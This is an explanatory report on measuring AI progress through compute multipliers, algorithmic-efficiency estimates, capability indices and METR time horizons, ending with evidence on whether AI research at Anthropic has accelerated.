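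Waiting for the curve to flatten can take a lot of compute, though it seems to remove the budget from the comparison. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* mentions a recent model that used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software from scratch. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that single-number benchmarks hide important trends in capability and safety, and proposes publishing curves of performance against compute instead.

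McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. The gap between old and new models therefore tends to widen as the token budget grows, so a single ratio doesn't fully describe the gain, as it would if each new curve were a copy of the old one shifted towards fewer tokens. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

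### When two curves cross

Suppose Model A scores higher than Model B when both use few thinking tokens, but Model B gains more from each extra token. As in the earlier examples, the reference family gains ten points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

| Tokens per problem | Model A's score | Model B's score | Multiplier of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 45 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 54 | 54 | 1 |
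| 1 million | 58 | 63 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 62 | 72 | 10 |

An evaluator with a budget of 10,000 tokens would conclude that A has three times B's effective training compute. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the same evaluator would conclude that B has ten times A's. Both conclusions are right, because the multiplier depends on the token budget, and it means little unless that budget is reported with it.

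The reference family needs a stated token budget too. Suppose its members also gain five points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At 10 million tokens, B's effective compute is 5e25 FLOP if the family gets the same budget, but 1.6e27 if the family gets only 10,000 tokens. The multiplier between A and B is 10 in both cases, because changing the family's budget scales both models' effective compute by the same factor. The multiplier would depend on the family's budget if larger members made better use of extra tokens. For example, if the family gained 15 points per tenfold increase in training compute at the largest budget, the multiplier at that budget would be 4.6.

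Models that use the same number of tokens can also use different amounts of compute. Producing a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so if A has 100 billion parameters and B has 20 billion, B can produce five tokens with the compute A needs for one. When A uses 1 million tokens and B uses 5 million, both use about 2e17 FLOP, and the multiplier is about 13 instead of 3.2.

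### Models trained past the compute-optimal point

Developers often train a small model on far more text than is optimal for their training compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Researchers disagree about how to measure the effective compute of such an "overtrained" model. One approach finds how much compute a reference model would need to match its performance, with that compute split well between parameters and data. Another multiplies the model's physical training compute by the efficiency gain from its training recipe, measured by comparing similarly balanced models.

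In an invented example, a developer spends 1e25 FLOP on a model with a quarter of the optimal number of parameters and four times the optimal number of tokens. At the optimum, the reducible loss (the loss above its floor) is the sum of two equal terms, one falling with parameters to the power 0.3 and the other with tokens to the same power. The developer's model then has a reducible loss about 9% higher than at the optimum. A well-proportioned model could reach the same loss with 57% of the compute. If the recipe has a gain of 5, the second method gives an effective compute of 5e25 FLOP and the first gives 2.9e25. If the previous model had an effective compute of 1e25 FLOP, a safety rule like Anthropic's old fourfold trigger would apply under the second method but not the first.

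Matching performance is the better way to describe what a model can do, and every multiplier so far has been defined that way. Multiplying compute by the gain instead shows how good a model the developer could have trained with the same compute and recipe if running costs didn't matter.

The compute needed to run a model affects which model is optimal. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets separate compute budgets for training and for answering. Answering takes 2Nk operations per token for a model with N parameters making k attempts, so a smaller model can make more attempts on the same budget. A budget of 140 billion operations per token allows a 70-billion-parameter model one attempt and a 7-billion-parameter model ten. If each attempt by the smaller model has a 10% chance of success on every question, at least one of its ten attempts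 succeeds 65% of the time.

That calculation overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because questions differ in difficulty. If the small model has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, its average is still 10%, but ten attempts solve only 45% of all the questions. Roberts and colleagues account for this variation and still find that the best models are much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They confirmed the prediction by training such models.

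All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only when someone can tell which attempt that is. Still, the result weakens the case for treating overtraining as waste. If the reference family is chosen for training efficiency alone, the comparison penalises developers who overtrain a model to save inference compute, because it doesn't count that saving.

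### What to report

The simplest option is to report a multiplier in training compute only, using the same stated inference budget for both models and noting whether either was trained on a teacher model's outputs. This suits questions about training, such as how much training compute a better architecture saves.

Adding inference compute to training compute suits questions about cost, but the total depends on how much people use the model. AlphaCode, a programming system that Davidson and colleagues examined, generates many candidate programs and submits a few. A version with about 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat a version with about 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The smaller version took about a hundredth of the training compute but needs about 33 times as much compute for each problem. If candidate programs average 500 tokens, the smaller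 version uses less total compute until it has been run on about 230,000 problems.

The fullest option is a surface that gives the score for every combination of training and inference compute. The invented reference family above has one:

score = 40 + 10 log₁₀(C / 1e24) + 5 log₁₀(T / 10,000)

C is training compute in FLOP and T is the number of tokens per problem. The family can score 60 with 1e26 FLOP of training and 10,000 tokens, with 1e25 FLOP and 1 million tokens, or with 1e24 FLOP and 100 million tokens. Measuring a real surface means testing every member of the family at several budgets, which takes a lot of compute at the top end. Reporting the multiplier at a low, a middle and a high budget is a compromise that takes less compute, and it is enough to reveal a reversal like the one between Models A and B.

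## Separating more compute from better methods

Dividing a compute multiplier by the ratio of two models' physical compute gives the ratio of their efficiencies. The physical compute is often a guess, and any error in the compute ratio changes the efficiency ratio by the same factor in the opposite direction.

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 show how much can depend on such a guess. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4e24 FLOP and offers a "speculative guesstimate" of 4e25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the later training. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. If we treat the two models as equally capable, the compute multiplier is 1, R1 used a tenth of the physical compute, and its recipe was ten times as efficient. If the o1 guess is off by a factor of three in either direction, R1's efficiency advantage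 could be as low as about 3 or as high as 30.

Even if the figure of 10 is correct, it wouldn't mean that DeepSeek invented methods ten times as good. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models work, and Epoch AI notes that several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Neither figure includes the compute that each company spent on earlier experiments.

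Uncertainty in the multiplier and in the compute both make the efficiency ratio less certain. If each could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 4.7.

### A regression on 809 models

With many models, a researcher can use regression to estimate how much of the difference in scores comes from compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that when compute and methods improved together, rising compute may have driven or enabled some of the gains attributed to software. A regression can separate the effects of compute and methods only if the data include models that depart from this trend, such as small models released late.

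The largest attempt so far is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. Their equation is

log odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual

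where C is training compute. The period effect represents progress that all developers share, and the developer effect represents what one developer's models have in common. The residual is whatever remains for each model.

Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives a compute factor. Models from the last period (July 2024 onwards) have an effect of 0.69 relative to the first (up to September 2023), so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute.

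Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. They compare the top-scoring model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top scorer in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

| Source of the gain | Change in log odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Residual | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

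Methods matter far more below the frontier. The compute needed to reach a guessing-corrected score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50 among the major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers are included. Efficiency also varies within a single developer. After adjusting for release period, models at the 90th percentile get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

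The frontier result depends heavily on its two end points. Llama 2 70B wasn't the most capable model of its time, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. Compute in this dataset rises nearly 5,000-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or only 13-fold over 19 months.

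The figure for GPT-4.5's compute, about 4e27 FLOP, is also an outside estimate, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The residual of −1.3 implies that, relative to other models from the same developer, GPT-4.5 is about 44 times less efficient than Llama 2 70B. GPT-4.5 may be that inefficient, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same pattern. When Mertens and colleagues drop the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, DeepSeek V3 becomes the top model. More compute still contributes the most, at +1.5, compared with +0.7 for shared progress.

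Compute's estimated share also depends on the slope, which drops from 0.79 to 0.47 when the fit includes only the 61 largest models from major developers. At that slope, the extra compute accounts for about two-thirds of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and shared progress is equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. The evidence supports the claim that compute was the largest single source of frontier gains in this period, but not an estimate as precise as 80% to 90%.

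### What a developer effect can show

A developer effect is how much better a company's models score, on average, than their compute and release date would predict. The table converts three effects into compute factors relative to small developers, with approximate intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Developer | Compute factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
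| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37 to 99 |

Microsoft's models clearly do better than their compute predicts, but the data are not enough to establish that OpenAI's methods beat those of a typical small developer. The intervals are also too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the slope of 0.79. If Microsoft's effect stayed the same while the slope varied across its 95% interval, the factor would range from 16 to about 2,600.

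Even a clear effect isn't enough to identify its cause. Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models in their definition of "secret sauce", along with engineering skill. Microsoft's Phi models, for example, learned largely from synthetic text, much of it written by stronger models. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached the 15% threshold with the least compute of any major developer's model, but Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling from the original. The 2.5e21 FLOP listed in the dataset appears to cover only the distillation.

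Training models on questions like those in MMLU-Pro would also raise a developer's effect, and so would underestimating its compute. Conversely, if outsiders overestimated the compute of all of a developer's models by a factor of three, its compute factor would be a third of what it should be.

The effect is also a single average over two and a half years, so it can't show whether a company was pulling ahead or falling behind. The main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the dataset has no figures for inference compute. Including them lowers the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but scale remains the largest factor.

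### Leading-edge and catch-up progress

Researchers also express improvements in methods as a yearly efficiency gain. Published figures range from about threefold to 60-fold, and much of the disagreement arises because they measure two different things.

Leading-edge progress is improvement in the methods behind the most capable models. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level already reached. In an invented example, the best model of 2024 scores 60 and took 1e25 FLOP to train. A year later, its developer trains a new model with 5e25 FLOP, and it scores 72. A rival trains a model partly on the leader's outputs, and it scores 60 with only 5e23 FLOP.

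If a reference family gains ten points for each tenfold increase in compute, the leader's 12-point gain corresponds to about a 16-fold increase in effective compute. The leader used five times as much physical compute, so its methods improved by a factor of about 3.2. The rival reached the same score with a twentieth of the compute the leader had used, so catch-up progress was 20-fold.

Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader's model and know the goal is achievable. But it isn't always faster, since a leader may find a method that works only at a scale followers can't afford.

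Growth in effective compute at the frontier equals growth in the largest training runs multiplied by the leading-edge rate. Using 20 in the example would overstate that growth as 100-fold instead of 16-fold.

### Threefold a year

The figure of about threefold comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They measured how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They fitted a trend in efficiency to all the models at once, rather than following record-setting models of either kind. A later calculation with updated data gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

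A model's score at predicting text is hard to inflate by practising test questions, but it doesn't reflect much of what developers now work on. The study covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers told MIT CSAIL that their approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. In a simplified version of the study's equation, only the amount of training data D matters:

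ln L = constant − β ln D − gt

L is the loss, t is time in years and g is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data. The data needed to reach a given loss then falls at a rate of g/β a year.

If developers with better methods also use more data, some of the improvement from methods appears in the regression as an effect of data, and the estimated rate of improvement is too low. If better methods let developers use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, the regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

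β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but the 2024 study's estimate was 0.04. Because β is in the denominator, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the study could overstate the rate of progress by a factor of nine. A threefold yearly gain would then be a gain of about 13%. This figure is closer to a worst case than a correction, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

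### Sixfold a year

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues replaced text prediction with their capability score from 38 benchmarks. With k set to the average Llama slope of 0.168, their formula gives the quality of each model's recipe:

b = C − k log F

Among non-distilled models that set a capability record when they came out, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three Llama families.

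A model with mediocre methods can set a capability record if it uses enough compute. Ho and colleagues therefore also tracked the models with the highest b at each date, regardless of capability, and found a gain of about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40 times.

Other methods gave different answers from the same capability scores. Fitting a slope to all models at once gave a 2.7-fold gain at the capability frontier, and adding release date to the regression as a second variable gave a 20-fold gain. Looking directly for models that reached a narrow band of capability with less compute gave gains from twofold to 400-fold, depending on the band, with a median of about tenfold.

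### Sixteen- to 60-fold a year

The highest well-known figures are explicitly about catch-up progress and come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which also appeared on LessWrong. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, it selects every model that reached the threshold with less compute than any earlier model that had reached it, and fits a line through them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed.

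The median across thresholds is 16-fold a year. A weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. The weights are subjective, and rates for the nine thresholds that count towards the average range from about 9-fold to 30,000-fold.

The 30,000-fold rate comes from the 45-point threshold. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach it, using an enormous amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with a far lower compute estimate. Methods did not improve that much in a week. Leaving out this threshold reduces the weighted average from 57 to about 25 but barely changes the median of 16, so the median is the better summary.

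Annualising short gaps can produce absurd rates. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4, released a month earlier, would amount to an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image classifiers, found that the choice of threshold could also change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold. Better methods seem to contribute little when early models can reach the threshold with a little more compute, and seem to account for almost all the progress when those models might never reach it.

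| Estimate | Measure of performance | What it follows | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | Trend across all models | 3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score from 38 benchmarks | Most capable models | 6x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score from 38 benchmarks | Models with the best recipes | 9x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score from 38 benchmarks | Cheapest models at a fixed level | 10x (median) |
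| MIRI, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Cheapest models at a fixed level | 16x (median) |

### Whether catch-up estimates are too high

Critics of the 16- to 60-fold range argue that newer models look efficient partly because developers have tuned them to benchmarks, or because test questions have leaked into their training data. This objection applies to any benchmark-based estimate, but especially to catch-up estimates, which are based on the models that score highest for their compute. It is a strong objection because giving older and newer models equal practice on test questions can remove most of the newer models' apparent lead.

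With reasoning training, some of the saving in training compute reappears as inference compute, because newer models think for longer before answering. One could still count reasoning as a better method, as the Transformer was. That argument holds if the question is whether somebody with few chips could train a dangerous model, because running it for a few important tasks may cost little. It is weaker for ordinary commercial use, where the cost of running a model can be decisive.

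A follower that distills a leader's model benefits from the leader's compute, but that compute isn't counted in the follower's total. Leaving it out is arguably correct when estimating how fast followers catch up, since future followers will also have stronger models to learn from. However, the resulting number doesn't measure how fast a developer could improve with nobody to copy. Removing distilled models made little difference to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, which was about fivefold with them and sixfold without. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the filter may have missed many cases.

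Estimates from 2026 of how fast methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI's best guess, which includes gains from post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. As a check, it compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing AI, cites a range of 3 to 60. In October, GovAI found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

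Whether compute or methods contribute more depends on how fast efficiency grows, which is uncertain. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale, when efficiency grows threefold a year, and 41% when efficiency grows tenfold.

### Better data or better algorithms

People often call the efficiency gain "algorithmic progress", but an efficiency ratio doesn't separate gains from new algorithms and gains from better training data. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone explain the measured rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's recipe about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet their architectures aren't very different.

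Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better data, and says the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case for this view. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on this data. The other possible explanation is scale dependence, meaning that a few old innovations become more valuable as compute grows. Epoch AI isn't sure that either explanation is large enough to account for the gain, partly because some studies find fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

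*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, goes further. It guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Its test case is nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. The essay suggests one way to split the 600-fold saving:

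| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The total compares real prices, but the four factors are guesses chosen to match it. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or a little less than twofold a year. That 100-fold saving still includes the software factor, which lowers the bill without necessarily reducing the number of operations.

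The essay warns that gains from this kind of software are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its usable share of their capacity falls from 60% to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. An outsider would see only an increase in compute, used at the usual 60%. Multiplying that increase by the company's 1.5-fold gain would overstate the total.

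One reader objected that the essay underrated algorithms, and compared three model families on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. It did so despite using an older, less efficient rule for splitting compute between model size and training data. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks.

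One proposed explanation for Gopher's lead is that it had much better data. Its training collection, MassiveText, had about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as the Pile, the public collection used to train the other two families. Gopher was the oldest of the three, so general progress over time can't explain its lead. The tenfold gap is good evidence that developers can differ greatly in efficiency without distillation, but it doesn't show whether DeepMind's advantage came from its books, its algorithms or its tuning. Training one architecture on both collections would help to separate the effect of the data from the other two, but DeepMind never released MassiveText.

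## Use in forecasting AI progress

Forecasters project how fast physical compute and efficiency will grow, multiply the two growth factors to get the growth in effective compute, and read future capability off a reference curve. For example, if the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year. If models in the reference family gain 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the forecast is a gain of about 13.6 points a year (9.2 × log₁₀ 30).

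The calculation can also be reversed to convert score gains into growth in effective compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Using the two average Llama rates, effective compute at the frontier grew 33-fold a year at 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 19-fold a year at 11.0 points.

### What the forecast inherits from the slope

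The table starts from the 14-point trend and assumes physical compute has been growing fivefold a year. The top row uses the older Llama 3.1 slope, and the other two use the averages.

| ECI points per tenfold compute | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Points a year if compute growth slows to twofold | Points a year if efficiency stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
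| 6.6 | 130x | 26x | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| 9.2 | 33x | 7x | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| 11.0 | 19x | 4x | 9.6 | 7.7 |

If compute and efficiency both keep growing at their past rates, all three rows forecast the same 14 points a year. The forecaster divides by the slope to get effective compute and multiplies by it to get back to capability, so an error in the slope cancels, and the result is the same as extrapolating the old scores directly. Converting to effective compute becomes useful when the forecaster expects growth in either compute or efficiency to change, but the forecast then depends heavily on the slope. A forecaster who trusts the Llama 3.1 slope would expect a chip shortage to have little effect on the yearly gain, while one who trusts the steepest slope would expect it to reduce the gain by almost a third.

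Simple extrapolation has recently underestimated progress. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, had the highest score, 154. Adding 14 points for the following year gives 168 for November 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The six-point difference corresponds to a factor of about 3.5 to 4.5 in effective compute, although the two scores come from different editions of the index. When Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, it also fell short of the following year's models, but only slightly, probably because reasoning models arrived just after the cut-off.

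### What ten times the compute buys in human terms

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that, once AI matches the best human professionals, a tenfold increase in effective compute would let a developer run three times as many copies of the AI, run each copy 1.25 times as fast, and move each copy up the ranking of human professionals by a factor of 20. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best, for example, is a factor of 10. The ranking can be extended past first place by imagining several Earths and comparing the AI with the best engineer on any of them.

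Greenblatt thinks ranks understate progress beyond the human range, and prefers a version in which each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession. He imagines an AI company that has just automated its research and can run 20,000 copies of its AI at 50 times human speed, each nearly as good as the best human researchers. A million-fold increase in effective compute would give it about 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about six standard deviations above the best humans.

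The figure of 1.2 comes mostly from exams. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on tests where the spread of human scores is known, with gaps of 1.2 on the LSAT law-school test and 0.5 on the SAT. Greenblatt puts the difference in their effective compute at a factor of 10 to 30. On the ECI, the two models are about seven points apart, which corresponds to a factor of only 4.5 to 6. That would raise the gain to between 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, but GPT-3.5's 90% interval on the index is 18 points wide, so the two estimates are compatible.

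Other evidence gives higher numbers. Greenblatt gets 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase from the training curve of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, and 2 to 6 from the correlation between brain size and IQ in people. He describes the error bars as huge and the whole essay as speculative. The exam comparison measures only ability, so it doesn't support the assumption that the extra copies and speed come in addition to the gain in ability. If returns to ability diminish just above the human range, an AI six standard deviations better than the best human in some field may not achieve much more than that person.

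### From capability scores to time horizons

Another way to make the forecast concrete is to convert it into METR's time horizon, the length of human task that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, fitted a line from capability score to the logarithm of the horizon using about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

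where C is the capability score on their original scale. The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizons. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same exercise, the median R² was 0.62.

With the average Llama slope, ten times the effective compute makes the horizon about four times as long. The factor is 2.8 with the Llama 3.1 slope and 5.5 with the Llama 2 slope. At the trend of 0.55 capability units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4 and a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). These appear to be weeks of 168 hours. At exactly 4.4 units, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is most of a year at 40 hours of work a week.

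Even with an R² of 0.85, the formula's predictions can be far off. If horizons among the measured models typically vary by a factor of 10, the typical prediction error is a factor of about 2.4. For example, the formula predicts a horizon of about 180 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI, but METR measured its horizon at 293 minutes. Some of the correlation also arises because capability and horizons have both risen over time.

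The straight-line trend is also doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A line fitted largely to models whose horizons were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would overestimate the horizons of later models.

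So far, forecasters who use time horizons have had to revise their predictions upwards. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because it had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up so much of developers' compute that its share can't keep rising quickly.

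### Thirty times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that these horizons bear little relation to real work. He compares horizons derived from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the same models, the ECI-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

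Naam's explanation is that benchmarks select for tidy tasks, since a computer has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's latest results and was published the day before Naam's essay, lends this some support. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models remain weaker where a task calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

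Naam lists three objections he received: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The last objection could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If 15% of the tasks that staff gave the AI were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

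How much a 33-fold gap matters for forecasting depends on whether it is growing. If horizons for real work also double every four months, they are about 20 months behind the benchmark horizons, and a forecaster can correct for that by moving the dates later. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, but if he is right, moving the dates won't be enough. His evidence is about the step from capability to useful work, which isn't involved when a compute multiplier compares two models on the same tests.

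### Whether progress has sped up

Doubling the yearly gain in capability score squares the yearly growth factor in effective compute, so a change of pace makes a large difference. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined straight lines to the best capability scores and estimated from the data that they meet in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. At the average Llama slope, this raises growth in effective compute from about 8-fold to about 60-fold a year. (The later rate is about 16 ECI points a year, a little above Epoch AI's more recent figure of 14.) In its own analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI also found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 90% faster. It also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

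When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration and steady progress seem equally likely beforehand, a detection would raise the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. The April 2024 break was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for a detection.

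Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted scores it hadn't been fitted to. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests). A separate line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models, described this progress best. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

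### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have started in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it wouldn't be surprised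 if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI's contribution to Anthropic's research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It says other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

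The public data also fit other explanations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 break appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Each company's progress has sped up about twofold once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Perhaps both gains came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that it also fits a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger class of model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, the case for a doubling is weaker, but much of the acceleration remains.

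Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several forecasters have since brought their dates forward.

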